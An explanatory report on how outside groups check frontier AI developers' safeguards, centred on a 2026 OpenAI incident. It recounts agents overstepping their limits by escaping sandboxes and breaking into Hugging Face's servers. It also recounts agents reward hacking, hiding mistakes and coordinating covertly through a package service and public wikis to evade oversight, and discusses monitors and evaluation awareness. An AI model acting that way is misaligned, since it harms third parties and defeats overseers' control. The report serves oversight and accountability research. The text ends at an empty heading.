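# How nonprofits and academics check AI developers' promised safeguards after public incidents

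## What does it mean to check an AI company's safeguards from outside?

Checking an AI company's safeguards from outside means finding out, without working for the company, whether the protections it describes exist and work as it says. The companies concerned are frontier developers, the few that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nonprofits, small specialist firms and university researchers do much of the checking, often after an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits people had set for it. The developer usually publishes an account of what went wrong and a list of new safeguards, and outsiders have to judge how far to trust both.

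In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on the developer's word, because developers cannot fully foresee the risks of their own systems and are under pressure to release the products whose safeguards they judge. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, welcomes outside assessment but says it cannot replace internal processes, because internal teams know their systems far better. Both points seem right. Outsiders have less reason to slant the findings but also much less information, so how well they can check a safeguard depends heavily on what the company lets them see.

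### Agents, sandboxes and safeguards

An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions over many steps with little human direction, whereas a chatbot answers a message and stops. An agent asked to fix a broken program may read the files, change the code, run it, look at the error and try again, for hours if necessary.

Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model away from outside systems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that restrict what code a model can run and whether its actions can affect anything outside. This isolation failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

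Each run leaves a transcript, which lets an investigator follow the agent's actions step by step and, where available, read the reasoning it wrote along the way (its "chain of thought"). The written reasoning is useful evidence but needs careful interpretation. When Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deceptive behaviour, assessed Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, it found that the model sometimes treated its chain of thought as something an audience would read.

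A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or stop harmful behaviour by an AI system or its users. Examples include the sandbox, a filter that blocks requests for weapons instructions, and a second AI model that reads transcripts and raises an alarm. Some safeguards involve no software, such as a rule about who may halt a test and who may restart it.

Many developers also publish a safety framework, which sets out the risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a given threshold. The nonprofit METR says it prototyped an early version of the idea, in which a developer matches its planned safeguards to the abilities it measures in its models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most of these efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have started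 to write parts of them into law. A framework is useful to outsiders because they can compare the company's later conduct with what it wrote beforehand.

### Monitoring, investigation, verification and audit

People use these four words loosely, and the differences affect how much a finding is worth.

Monitoring is continuous. For example, a watchdog group saves each version of a developer's safety framework and flags the edits. Investigation reconstructs one event. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days to understand how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. Verification tests a stated claim, as when METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. An audit assesses a company against a standard. An auditor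 might check the records of one model's release to see whether staff followed the release rules in the safety framework.

The terms "monitoring" and "audit" regularly cause confusion. Developers use "monitoring" for a safeguard in which they watch their own agents, while a watchdog's monitoring means watching the developer. "Audit" suggests more than most outside work delivers. METR published a note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, because people had mistaken it for an auditor when it was running evaluations, which measure what models can do. A good evaluation may contribute to an audit, but by itself it does not show whether a company kept to its rules.

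Brundage and colleagues define a full audit as requiring deep access to non-public information, and by that definition no frontier developer had undergone one as of December 2025. They count METR's earlier review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first examples of the lightest grade of audit. They want auditors to judge a company against regulations and industry best practice as well as its stated policies. A company with lax policies could easily pass an audit based on those policies alone.

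### Who does the checking

Technical evaluators run experiments on models and, increasingly, on the systems around them. METR studies the most advanced agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. It became a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose) in 2026 and says it ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025. Redwood Research studies how to limit the damage a misaligned model could do, and advises governments and companies, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These groups can find out how a safeguard fails, but they need the developer's consent to examine anything beyond the public product.

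Commitment watchdogs such as The Midas Project and AI Lab Watch compare what companies have promised with what they have done, relying mainly on the public record. This work takes more patience than equipment, and no company can prevent them from doing it. But they will miss broken promises that leave no public evidence.

Consumer and child-safety groups use products the way a customer would, sometimes through an account registered to a teenager. This lets them show that a promised protection does not work for the people it is supposed to protect, but they have little means of finding out why. Litigators can learn more, since a lawsuit that survives its early stages can force a company to hand over internal documents and make its staff testify under oath. That takes years, however, and a settlement may keep the documents secret.

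University researchers contribute methods that others can repeat, and they often study questions no company has asked them to examine. People who run incident databases collect reports of harm, which lets researchers study many cases at once. Brundage and colleagues checked their proposed list of risks for auditors against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database to look for gaps. The list covered every case except those that did not involve frontier AI and those that did little harm. These databases contain only what people report, so they miss failures that nobody outside the company noticed.

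Unlike regulators, these groups cannot demand information or penalise a company that breaks the law. They also differ from government testing institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which has state backing and a large technical staff. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its purpose as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. The institute tests models, often before release, but does not license or fine anyone.

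Writers on AI evaluation disagree about how much outside checking can achieve without legal force. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a critical essay, argues that evaluations make sense only where regulation requires them and attaches consequences to bad results, and that they divert effort from getting such regulation passed. Brundage and colleagues agree that private checking alone would be inadequate. They want governments to set minimum standards and discipline negligent auditors, but would leave most of the auditing to private bodies because they think governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists in such a fast-moving field. Brundage has since launched AVERI, a nonprofit think tank, to work out how such a system could become universal. The critics' point about consequences still holds, because in most places an outside group that finds a serious fault can do little besides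 publish it.

### What each level of access shows

Outside reviewers start with public documents: safety frameworks, incident reports, and the "system cards" in which developers describe a new model. Anyone can use these to establish what a company promised, when, and whether the wording later changed, but the documents rarely show whether the company's statements are true. According to Brundage and colleagues, published material seldom gives the precise conditions of a test or reveals whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

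Outsiders can also gather direct evidence by using the product. If a company promises that its chatbot will no longer give a certain kind of dangerous advice, an outsider can ask for that advice many times and in many ways. This is the right test for a promise about the product because it covers what users encounter, but it is a poor way to learn what the underlying model could do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the product's protections can hide the model's full abilities, and that limits on use may leave a tester with too few results for sound statistics. Product testing also cannot reach unreleased systems, such as the internal-only model behind most of the Hugging Face incident.

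Special model access means that the developer opens a private channel to an evaluator, often before release. Charnock and colleagues sort it into three depths:

- With black-box access the evaluator sends requests and reads the outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought. The developer may also supply a version that does not refuse requests, or switch off its filters, which helps to separate what the model can do from what the safeguards block.
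- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word.
- White-box access opens the whole model, including the option of training it further to see what comes out.

Deeper access makes an evaluator less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also increases the harm that a leak or a dishonest evaluator could do. The length of access matters too, and Apollo Research and the UK institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

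Even with generous access and more time, outside evaluators face the problem that models increasingly notice when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Apollo Research (2026) expects this to get harder to detect, because more capable models should be better at concealing that they have noticed. In the Gemini 4 Argon assessment, the model misbehaved much less than its predecessors but remarked more often that it might be under evaluation, so Apollo lowered its confidence in the improvement. Testing a finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which originated much earlier in development.

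This is why there is interest in work inside the company, including by embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access to its systems and staff. Someone inside can check whether a monitor was switched on during a particular run, or ask the engineer who received the alarm what happened next. In one such exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and, according to METR, found several new weaknesses. Someone with only a system card would have been very unlikely to find them.

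Even auditors with inside access to a company can miss things. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and can find glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but they take most of what the company says at face value. The second level takes months and draws on staff interviews and internal records. Auditors can then show that practice departs from policy in the areas they sample, but they would probably still miss a long-running effort to conceal something. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the first level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and the second $1 million or more. The two highest levels are meant to catch deliberate deception, but as of January 2026 nobody could yet carry them out.

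### What makes a promise checkable

Suppose a company says after an incident, "We will strengthen monitoring." Hiring one more engineer would make that true. So would almost anything else, which means that no evidence could ever show that the company had broken its word. To be checkable, the promise needs a scope, a measure and a date. An invented example:

> By 31 October 2026, automated monitors will read the transcript of every internal test in which one of our frontier models uses tools. In trials with planted misbehaviour, they will alert an engineer within ten minutes in at least 95 per cent of cases. We will publish both figures every quarter.

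A company would now fail if it ran a single unmonitored test in November, or if its monitor had a detection rate of 90 per cent. Both figures are necessary because a company could otherwise monitor every test with a monitor that catches nothing, or use an excellent monitor on only a tenth of its tests.

Real announcements tend to mix vague promises with specific ones. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was investing "significantly more compute resources" in monitoring its models' reasoning, but gave no amount. The same post says OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all evaluations and all training by trial and reward in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Someone with the logs could check the last two statements, but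 would first need to know how OpenAI decides which alerts are "most severe" and which models reach the capability threshold.

A company that claims a safeguard works also has to specify which attackers it works against. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that every outside report state the claim being tested, and that a test of a safeguard match the attacker it is supposed to stop. Otherwise, readers may mistake a filter that stops casual users for one that stops experts. The effort put into a test can affect the result just as much. In one set of cyber tests by the UK institute, which the playbook cites, raising the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (word fragments) improved its performance by up to 59 per cent, and scores were still rising at the upper limit. It is therefore hard to assess a promise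 that a model "cannot" do something until the company says how hard anyone tried to make the model do it.

Finally, the wording of a promise determines who can check it. With the invented promise above, a watchdog working from public documents could confirm only that the company had published the quarterly figures. To check whether the figures were right, someone would need access to the company's own logs.

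## What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face, and what did developers promise afterwards?

OpenAI, whose agents caused the July 2026 incident, published the fullest account of it in a technical report on 26 August. The report followed an internal investigation, whose key findings were validated by outside advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI limited the two groups to the events of 7 to 13 July. Readers have little besides OpenAI's own account of what staff knew in May and June and what they did on 19 July.

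The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could reach Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages and had its own internet connection.

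### The warnings in May and June

The trouble started during ordinary training, weeks before the test. On 8 May an agent working on a spreadsheet needed files it could not access. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, but left a file there. On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, left a note asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were using the service as a message board. By 26 May some of them had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

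Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents going online where OpenAI had not allowed it. The company does not name the team or say what it did with the information. Training continued, and the internal-only model that later led the intrusion learned some of its habits while the message board and the internet connection were available.

A second warning came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, which is a serious gap in the report. The tool had detected the scanning and the responders had roughly understood the activity, so a better detector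 would not have changed the outcome that day.

### The repair and the restart

Heavy traffic from the agents brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route they knew about. They then brought a rebuilt version online and told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

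According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time that the message board existed, or realise how much the communication between agents mattered. Some staff had seen the board in late May and others had identified it on 27 June, but this information had not reached the people handling the repair, who dealt only with a break-in to one piece of software. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect, and OpenAI then resumed using models that had trained with it. Agents were online again on 8 July and had built a new board by the end of that day.

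### The intrusion and its discovery

On 9 July agents broke out of their sandboxes by exploiting further flaws. The next day one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and shared them on the board. Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from one process on one server to administrator-level control across several clusters of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the company's servers, collected credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The internal-only model did most of this, with some help from agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody at OpenAI noticed.

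Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI asked the company the next day, as a customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

An alert about a different attack led OpenAI to discover what had happened. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. Some of these agents ran on another unreleased model from the same family as Astra, the company's next major model. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including the monitoring tool's credentials.

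On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found OpenAI's server name and the same outside account. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible, and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down every workload that used models from the internal-only model's family, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version.

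### OpenAI's diagnosis

In the summary it published alongside the technical report, OpenAI names four patterns of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended:

- Reward hacking means getting a high score by a route the designers of a task did not intend. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a software library got access to the original and copied it. It received a high reward, which made similar conduct more likely.
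- The agents persisted with tasks that may have been impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.
- Agents communicated without authorisation. OpenAI thinks this grew out of training in which it taught models to cooperate through an official tool. The more serious cases became much more common over one training run.
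- Agents adopted goals from one another. One paused, reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then went ahead after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part at all.

OpenAI also blames missing safeguards. It already had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning, but had not run them on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors for its retrospective analysis. If the current system includes those improvements, detecting the same behaviour again is a fairly easy test. The estimate also assumes that the people receiving the alert would have acted on it, but the staff on call on 27 June did not act on an alert.

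In the technical report, OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". This is hard to accept in full, because OpenAI's own chronology shows that agents had built a message board and reached the internet in May during unrelated training tasks. On 16 September the company disclosed six more cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the earliest dated from the previous October and that the cases included models concealing mistakes and uploading files to public websites. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told them that the causes were inadequate security controls and models improving faster than the company had expected.

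The two documents of 26 August also differ on how much blame OpenAI accepts. The summary says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", whereas the full report says they "could have". By writing "should", OpenAI concedes that staff fell short of some standard, not just that things might have gone better, and an investigator can then ask which standard and who missed it. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, but gives no date for publishing the result. Forlini points out that OpenAI also left out the exact prompt that researchers gave the agents. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how clearly OpenAI had told the agents what was off limits.

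### The promises

OpenAI made the first promise under pressure from other companies. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise of 24 July to publish a technical report once its review was complete. The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for the details of the attack and for $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published the report about a month later, so anyone can confirm that it kept its promise.

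The larger promises began on 18 August with OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company said it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It presented the pause as partly a response to the Hugging Face incident, but it had also concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber abilities in its Preparedness Framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that this safety framework already committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. The pause therefore partly fulfilled an older promise.

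The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic, by contrast, argued in August that its existing safeguards made a pause unnecessary. In February, Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI added further promises in the technical report of 26 August and the disclosure policy of 16 September. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, about the evidence it thinks developers should have before continuing a major training run. It published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. The table lists the main promises. "Inside" means a checker would need the company's records or systems.

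| Date (2026) | Promise and scope | Evidence that the company kept it | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Hold the largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs give more evidence of alignment; no threshold given | Computing records showing when the run began, and the written case for starting it | Inside |
| 18 August | Monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools | A complete list of runs, matched against the monitor's logs | Inside |
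| 18 August | Aim to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor surfacing a concern; for the most severe, pause unless staff can show within a further 30 minutes that it is false | Times of alerts, decisions and pauses, including in drills | Inside |
| 18 August | Revise the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards in both training and deployment; no date given | A new published version | Public |
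| 26 August | Block high-risk work from the internet, directly or through other services, except for a controlled cache | Network settings, and attempts by outside testers to get through | Inside |
| 26 August | Train models to stop safely when a task is broken, distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their permissions; no targets given | Training records, and fewer violations on new tests | Partly public, for released models |
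| 26 August | Define which behaviour staff must escalate, and who may stop or restart a run; no date given | The written rules, and records of a later incident in which staff followed them | Inside |
| 16 September | Disclose incidents within 6 business days if ready, or 12 if they need a minor investigation; complex cases take longer | The date staff flagged each case, compared with the date of publication | Partly public |
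| September | Amodei, for Anthropic, and Altman, for OpenAI: admit embedded evaluators | Named evaluators who confirm what they can examine | Partly public |
| 18 November | Run frontier training without live internet access, and stop work automatically if a model gets online | Network records and a deliberately staged breach | Inside |
| 18 November | Be able to stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt | Timed, unannounced drills | Inside |
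| 18 November | Use safety cases, and review each model before it moves from research to staff use and then to release | A dated safety case and review for each step | Inside, unless OpenAI publishes them |

Some of these promises describe work that OpenAI had not finished. The technical report lists new protections under "Changes made", but several entries describe things that OpenAI "is developing" or "is establishing". One of them, a tool for halting evaluations across the company, has no completion date.

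Within weeks of OpenAI's promise about internet access, a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's November post. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for a second time, from 20 September to 1 October. Outsiders cannot tell whether the August controls failed or OpenAI had not yet applied them to that model. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that the company had set its strongest models to attack the new defences, and that they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. This at least suggests that the tests were demanding.

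A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), details the November stopping system. The system's 35-second limit runs from the order to halt, so it excludes the time people take to notice a problem and decide what to do. Noticing and deciding took hours on 19 July, and on 27 June staff decided not to stop. The August rule that staff must pause when they cannot show that an alert is false does more than this system to address the June failure, provided that OpenAI classes such an alert as one of the most severe.

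Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. In August, OpenAI put the amount at roughly 20 per cent of what it used to run the monitored models, which gives it a reason to narrow coverage later. So far it has widened coverage instead. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the company said it monitored all internal uses of its models that involved tools. Someone with access could test this by picking tool-using runs at random and asking for the monitor's record of each.

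Outsiders can test the training changes more directly than the other promises about the models' own behaviour. They can give a released model a task with a missing file and see whether it reports the problem or looks for a way around its limits. A good result would be weaker evidence about models in the laboratory, because a model may behave well as a product and much worse in an internal test. After the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and surrounding software used in its products.

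The public sees only the date of publication, which isn't enough to check whether OpenAI met its disclosure deadlines. An outsider would also need to know when an employee flagged the case and why OpenAI put it on the six-day, twelve-day or open-ended track. Fried and Sabin add that security and legal obligations can delay the details further.

Embedded evaluators could see those records and most of the others marked "Inside", so the September pledges by Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, matter more than their single row in the table suggests. An announcement that evaluators had arrived would be weak evidence by itself. The evidence would be stronger if the evaluators also said which logs they could open, which staff they could question and whether the company could remove anything from their findings.

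## How can outsiders track AI agents and find incidents that nobody has reported?

OpenAI's disclosure policy, adopted in September 2026, takes effect only when an employee flags a case. Outsiders can look for incidents without waiting for that, either by collecting what journalists, users and victims have already published or by searching the open internet for traces that agents leave. The collecting is better organised, but a few volunteers who searched for traces made the year's more surprising discovery, that OpenAI's agents had been using a German wiki as a message board.

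### How a news story becomes a database entry

The AI Incident Database depends on people submitting reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes it as one of several similar voluntary collections, in which members of the public submit alleged incidents, the people running the collection filter them, and anyone can search the result.

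The filter needs a rule for what counts as an incident. Wei and Heim use a broad one that includes events that caused harm and "near misses", which could have caused harm but did not, and excludes mere hazards. For example, a poorly secured sandbox is a hazard. If an agent escapes it and does no damage, that is a near miss, and if the agent deletes a stranger's files, that is a harm event. As of July 2025 there was no agreed definition of an AI incident, so two groups compiling incidents from the same news could arrive at different totals.

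The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates much more of the work in its AI Incidents Monitor. The monitor links news articles to an event, and AI writes a summary and labels the event an "incident" or a "hazard". This is fast enough that the monitor had entries on the German wiki on 4 September, the day the story broke. But the entries contain serious errors. The agents used the wiki in May and June 2026, but OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) gives a starting date of May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts the same event in spring 2024. A third entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), appeared two days later and merges the wiki incident with the attack on Hugging Face. Someone using these entries to count incidents by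 year would count the wiki three times and could put it in the wrong year twice.

The monitor's labels can also be wrong. The summary in OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* describes agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking other companies' systems, but the monitor classed this as a hazard on the grounds that the article described no harm that had already happened. The article was apparently about future dangers, and the label reflected that focus instead of the events behind it. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's information as its official view.

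The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes reports from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them in five ways: by severity of harm, risk tier under the EU's AI Act, cause, broad risk domain (of which there are seven), and narrower subdomain (of which there are 24). MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether models can do this as consistently as people. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports of ten incidents and classified them separately, then resolved their differences to reach a consensus. Eight language models classified the same incidents, and the researchers compared the models' answers with that consensus.

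The categories for severity and the EU risk tier have a natural order, so the team measured agreement on them with quadratic weighted kappa. This measure weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so that a gap of two steps counts four times as much as a gap of one, and compares the total with what chance would produce. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two humans scored 0.56 against each other on the EU risk tier but only 0.31 on severity, where their weighted disagreement was 69 per cent of what chance would produce.

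With the original instructions, several of the eight models matched or beat the human baseline on severity, cause and domain, but four scored below zero on the EU risk tier. The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline on every scheme. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94 per cent of the time on average, compared with 69 per cent for Haiku 4.5, the least consistent.

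The pilot provides reasonable support for using a model to save labour, but it is weak evidence that the labels are right. With ten incidents, one changed answer can move an exact-match score by ten percentage points. The team also refined its instructions on the same ten incidents it used for the final score, though it plans to hold some back in future. The baseline was also lenient, because it measures how far the reviewers agreed before discussion, while the models' scores measure agreement with the reviewers' later consensus. Each reviewer would probably have scored higher against that consensus than against the other reviewer. Small changes in the tracker's severity labels may therefore not be meaningful.

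Better sorting cannot add facts missing from the original reports. Wei and Heim argue that independent databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, partly because industry and government have not committed to them. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. They contrast this with a US directory of dam safety incidents, which draws on federal programmes, dam engineers, professional bodies and private collections. That directory may include records from people who worked on a failed dam, while a search for an AI agent will more often turn up a news story.

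### Searching for traces of agents

After the Hugging Face incident, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, researchers known as the Nightingale collective, tried several ways of finding other AI agents on the internet. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, quotes their account of the method that worked. The researchers asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, which kinds of website an agent might manage to write to even if its developer meant it only to read, and it listed early wikis among others. They used a script to follow up each category, and in late August the search led to DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers.

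According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), DseWiki had received about 20 edits in the decade before agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on it. Other reports put the number of posts between 15,000 and 18,000. About 13,000 of the edits came in a single week in June. A moderator deleted many of the pages, but researchers rebuilt them from the edit history. They found agents exchanging answers to what looked like timed research tasks and advice on getting round OpenAI's restrictions. When the moderator began deleting pages, one agent told the others where to find a backup.

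Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) explains that the researchers could read the posts but not the private reasoning behind them, so they had to make educated guesses. One guess was that the agents belonged to OpenAI. About half the accounts had names that referred to the company, but anyone can choose such a name. Server logs pointed to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many others. Together these clues made a good case without proving it. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

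The collective published its data, so other people could continue the search within hours. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that traced likely activity to at least 14 sites. Most of these finds were only a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not link most of the sites to any company.

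Satter and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters on 9 September, reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups. Many had found the same text or usernames that were on the German wiki on other sites, left at around the same time. Others looked for work on the same obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. The sites they found included a chemistry wiki set up by a Massachusetts teacher in 2008, personal sites belonging to two Polish tech workers, and link-shortening services at two universities.

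Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, Von Arx's group counted 23, and Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found traces on at least ten. Reuters could not verify every claim, but everyone its reporters spoke to put the number above ten, and most had identified the same core set of sites. That agreement is fairly strong evidence that the activity spread well beyond one wiki. Von Arx said "we have no idea how much is out there," and the agreement is much weaker evidence of the full extent, because nearly everyone was searching for patterns from the same German pages.

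This kind of search is also more likely to find careless agents. The ones on DseWiki used their developer's name, repeated themselves and flooded a site that almost nobody else was using. A few agents posting under ordinary names on a busy forum would have been far harder to find, so if the same search found nothing, that would be weak evidence that no agents were there.

Outsiders can also search what users post about their own agents and chatbots. In 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched public user reports for behaviour that resembled scheming. Such reports can reveal problems in everyday use that no journalist has covered, but they need careful checking. A user may mistake an ordinary bug for deceit, crop out the instruction that explains the behaviour, or repost somebody else's case as new. People are also much more likely to post about an agent that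 lied to them than about one that worked properly. A rise in posts may reflect worse behaviour, more users, or a fashion for sharing such stories.

### Did outsiders notice before OpenAI?

DseWiki's moderator was the first person outside OpenAI known to have noticed the activity there, and began clearing it up as spam on 2 June. The researchers found the activity almost three months later, when OpenAI probably already knew about it.

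*OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) states that nobody noticed until late August and that nothing in OpenAI's monitoring flagged the edits. The moderator's actions in June show that the first claim is wrong, and the second is doubtful. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents stopped abruptly after visits from people or systems linked to known OpenAI addresses. The researchers inferred that employees had discovered the activity and shut the agents down. This fits with agent edits falling to zero on 22 June, though there was another burst on 1 and 2 July. If OpenAI did step in, it either missed some agents or later started others that behaved the same way.

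Unnamed sources also told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before the story appeared on 4 September. OpenAI has not said when it found out. It had sent the European Commission a report on the wiki, but the Commission would not say when that report arrived. The visits suggest that OpenAI knew in June, and the sources suggest that it knew some time in the summer. Either way, OpenAI probably knew before the researchers did, but the researchers were the first to tell the public.

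Two operators of sites the agents had used heard from OpenAI after journalists investigated the incident. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, at first told Reuters that he had heard nothing from the company. A few hours after the reporters took their findings to OpenAI, it sent him an unsigned email about the incident. The University of Toronto, which runs one of the link shorteners, heard from OpenAI shortly after the article came out.

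### Incidents that leave no public trace

Outsiders depend on whoever holds the records to find agents that misbehave entirely inside a company's network, because web searches won't find them. The largest collection of such incidents so far is in METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from sandboxes or gained permissions they should not have had, while others fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done.

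Outsiders could have seen hardly any of this. METR had the material because four companies agreed to provide it, and a company that refused would have contributed no incidents and looked better as a result. Any ranking based on voluntary disclosures would have the same problem, because a company that monitors well and discloses openly will report more incidents than one that doesn't monitor or disclose.

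Outside testers' own records can also contain incidents. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute said it had documented 19 actions in which models tried to compromise real people or organisations during its cyber tests in July. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Using these counts to compare how dangerous the models are would require knowing at least how many tests each model took and how similar the tests were.

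### Why counts are not rates

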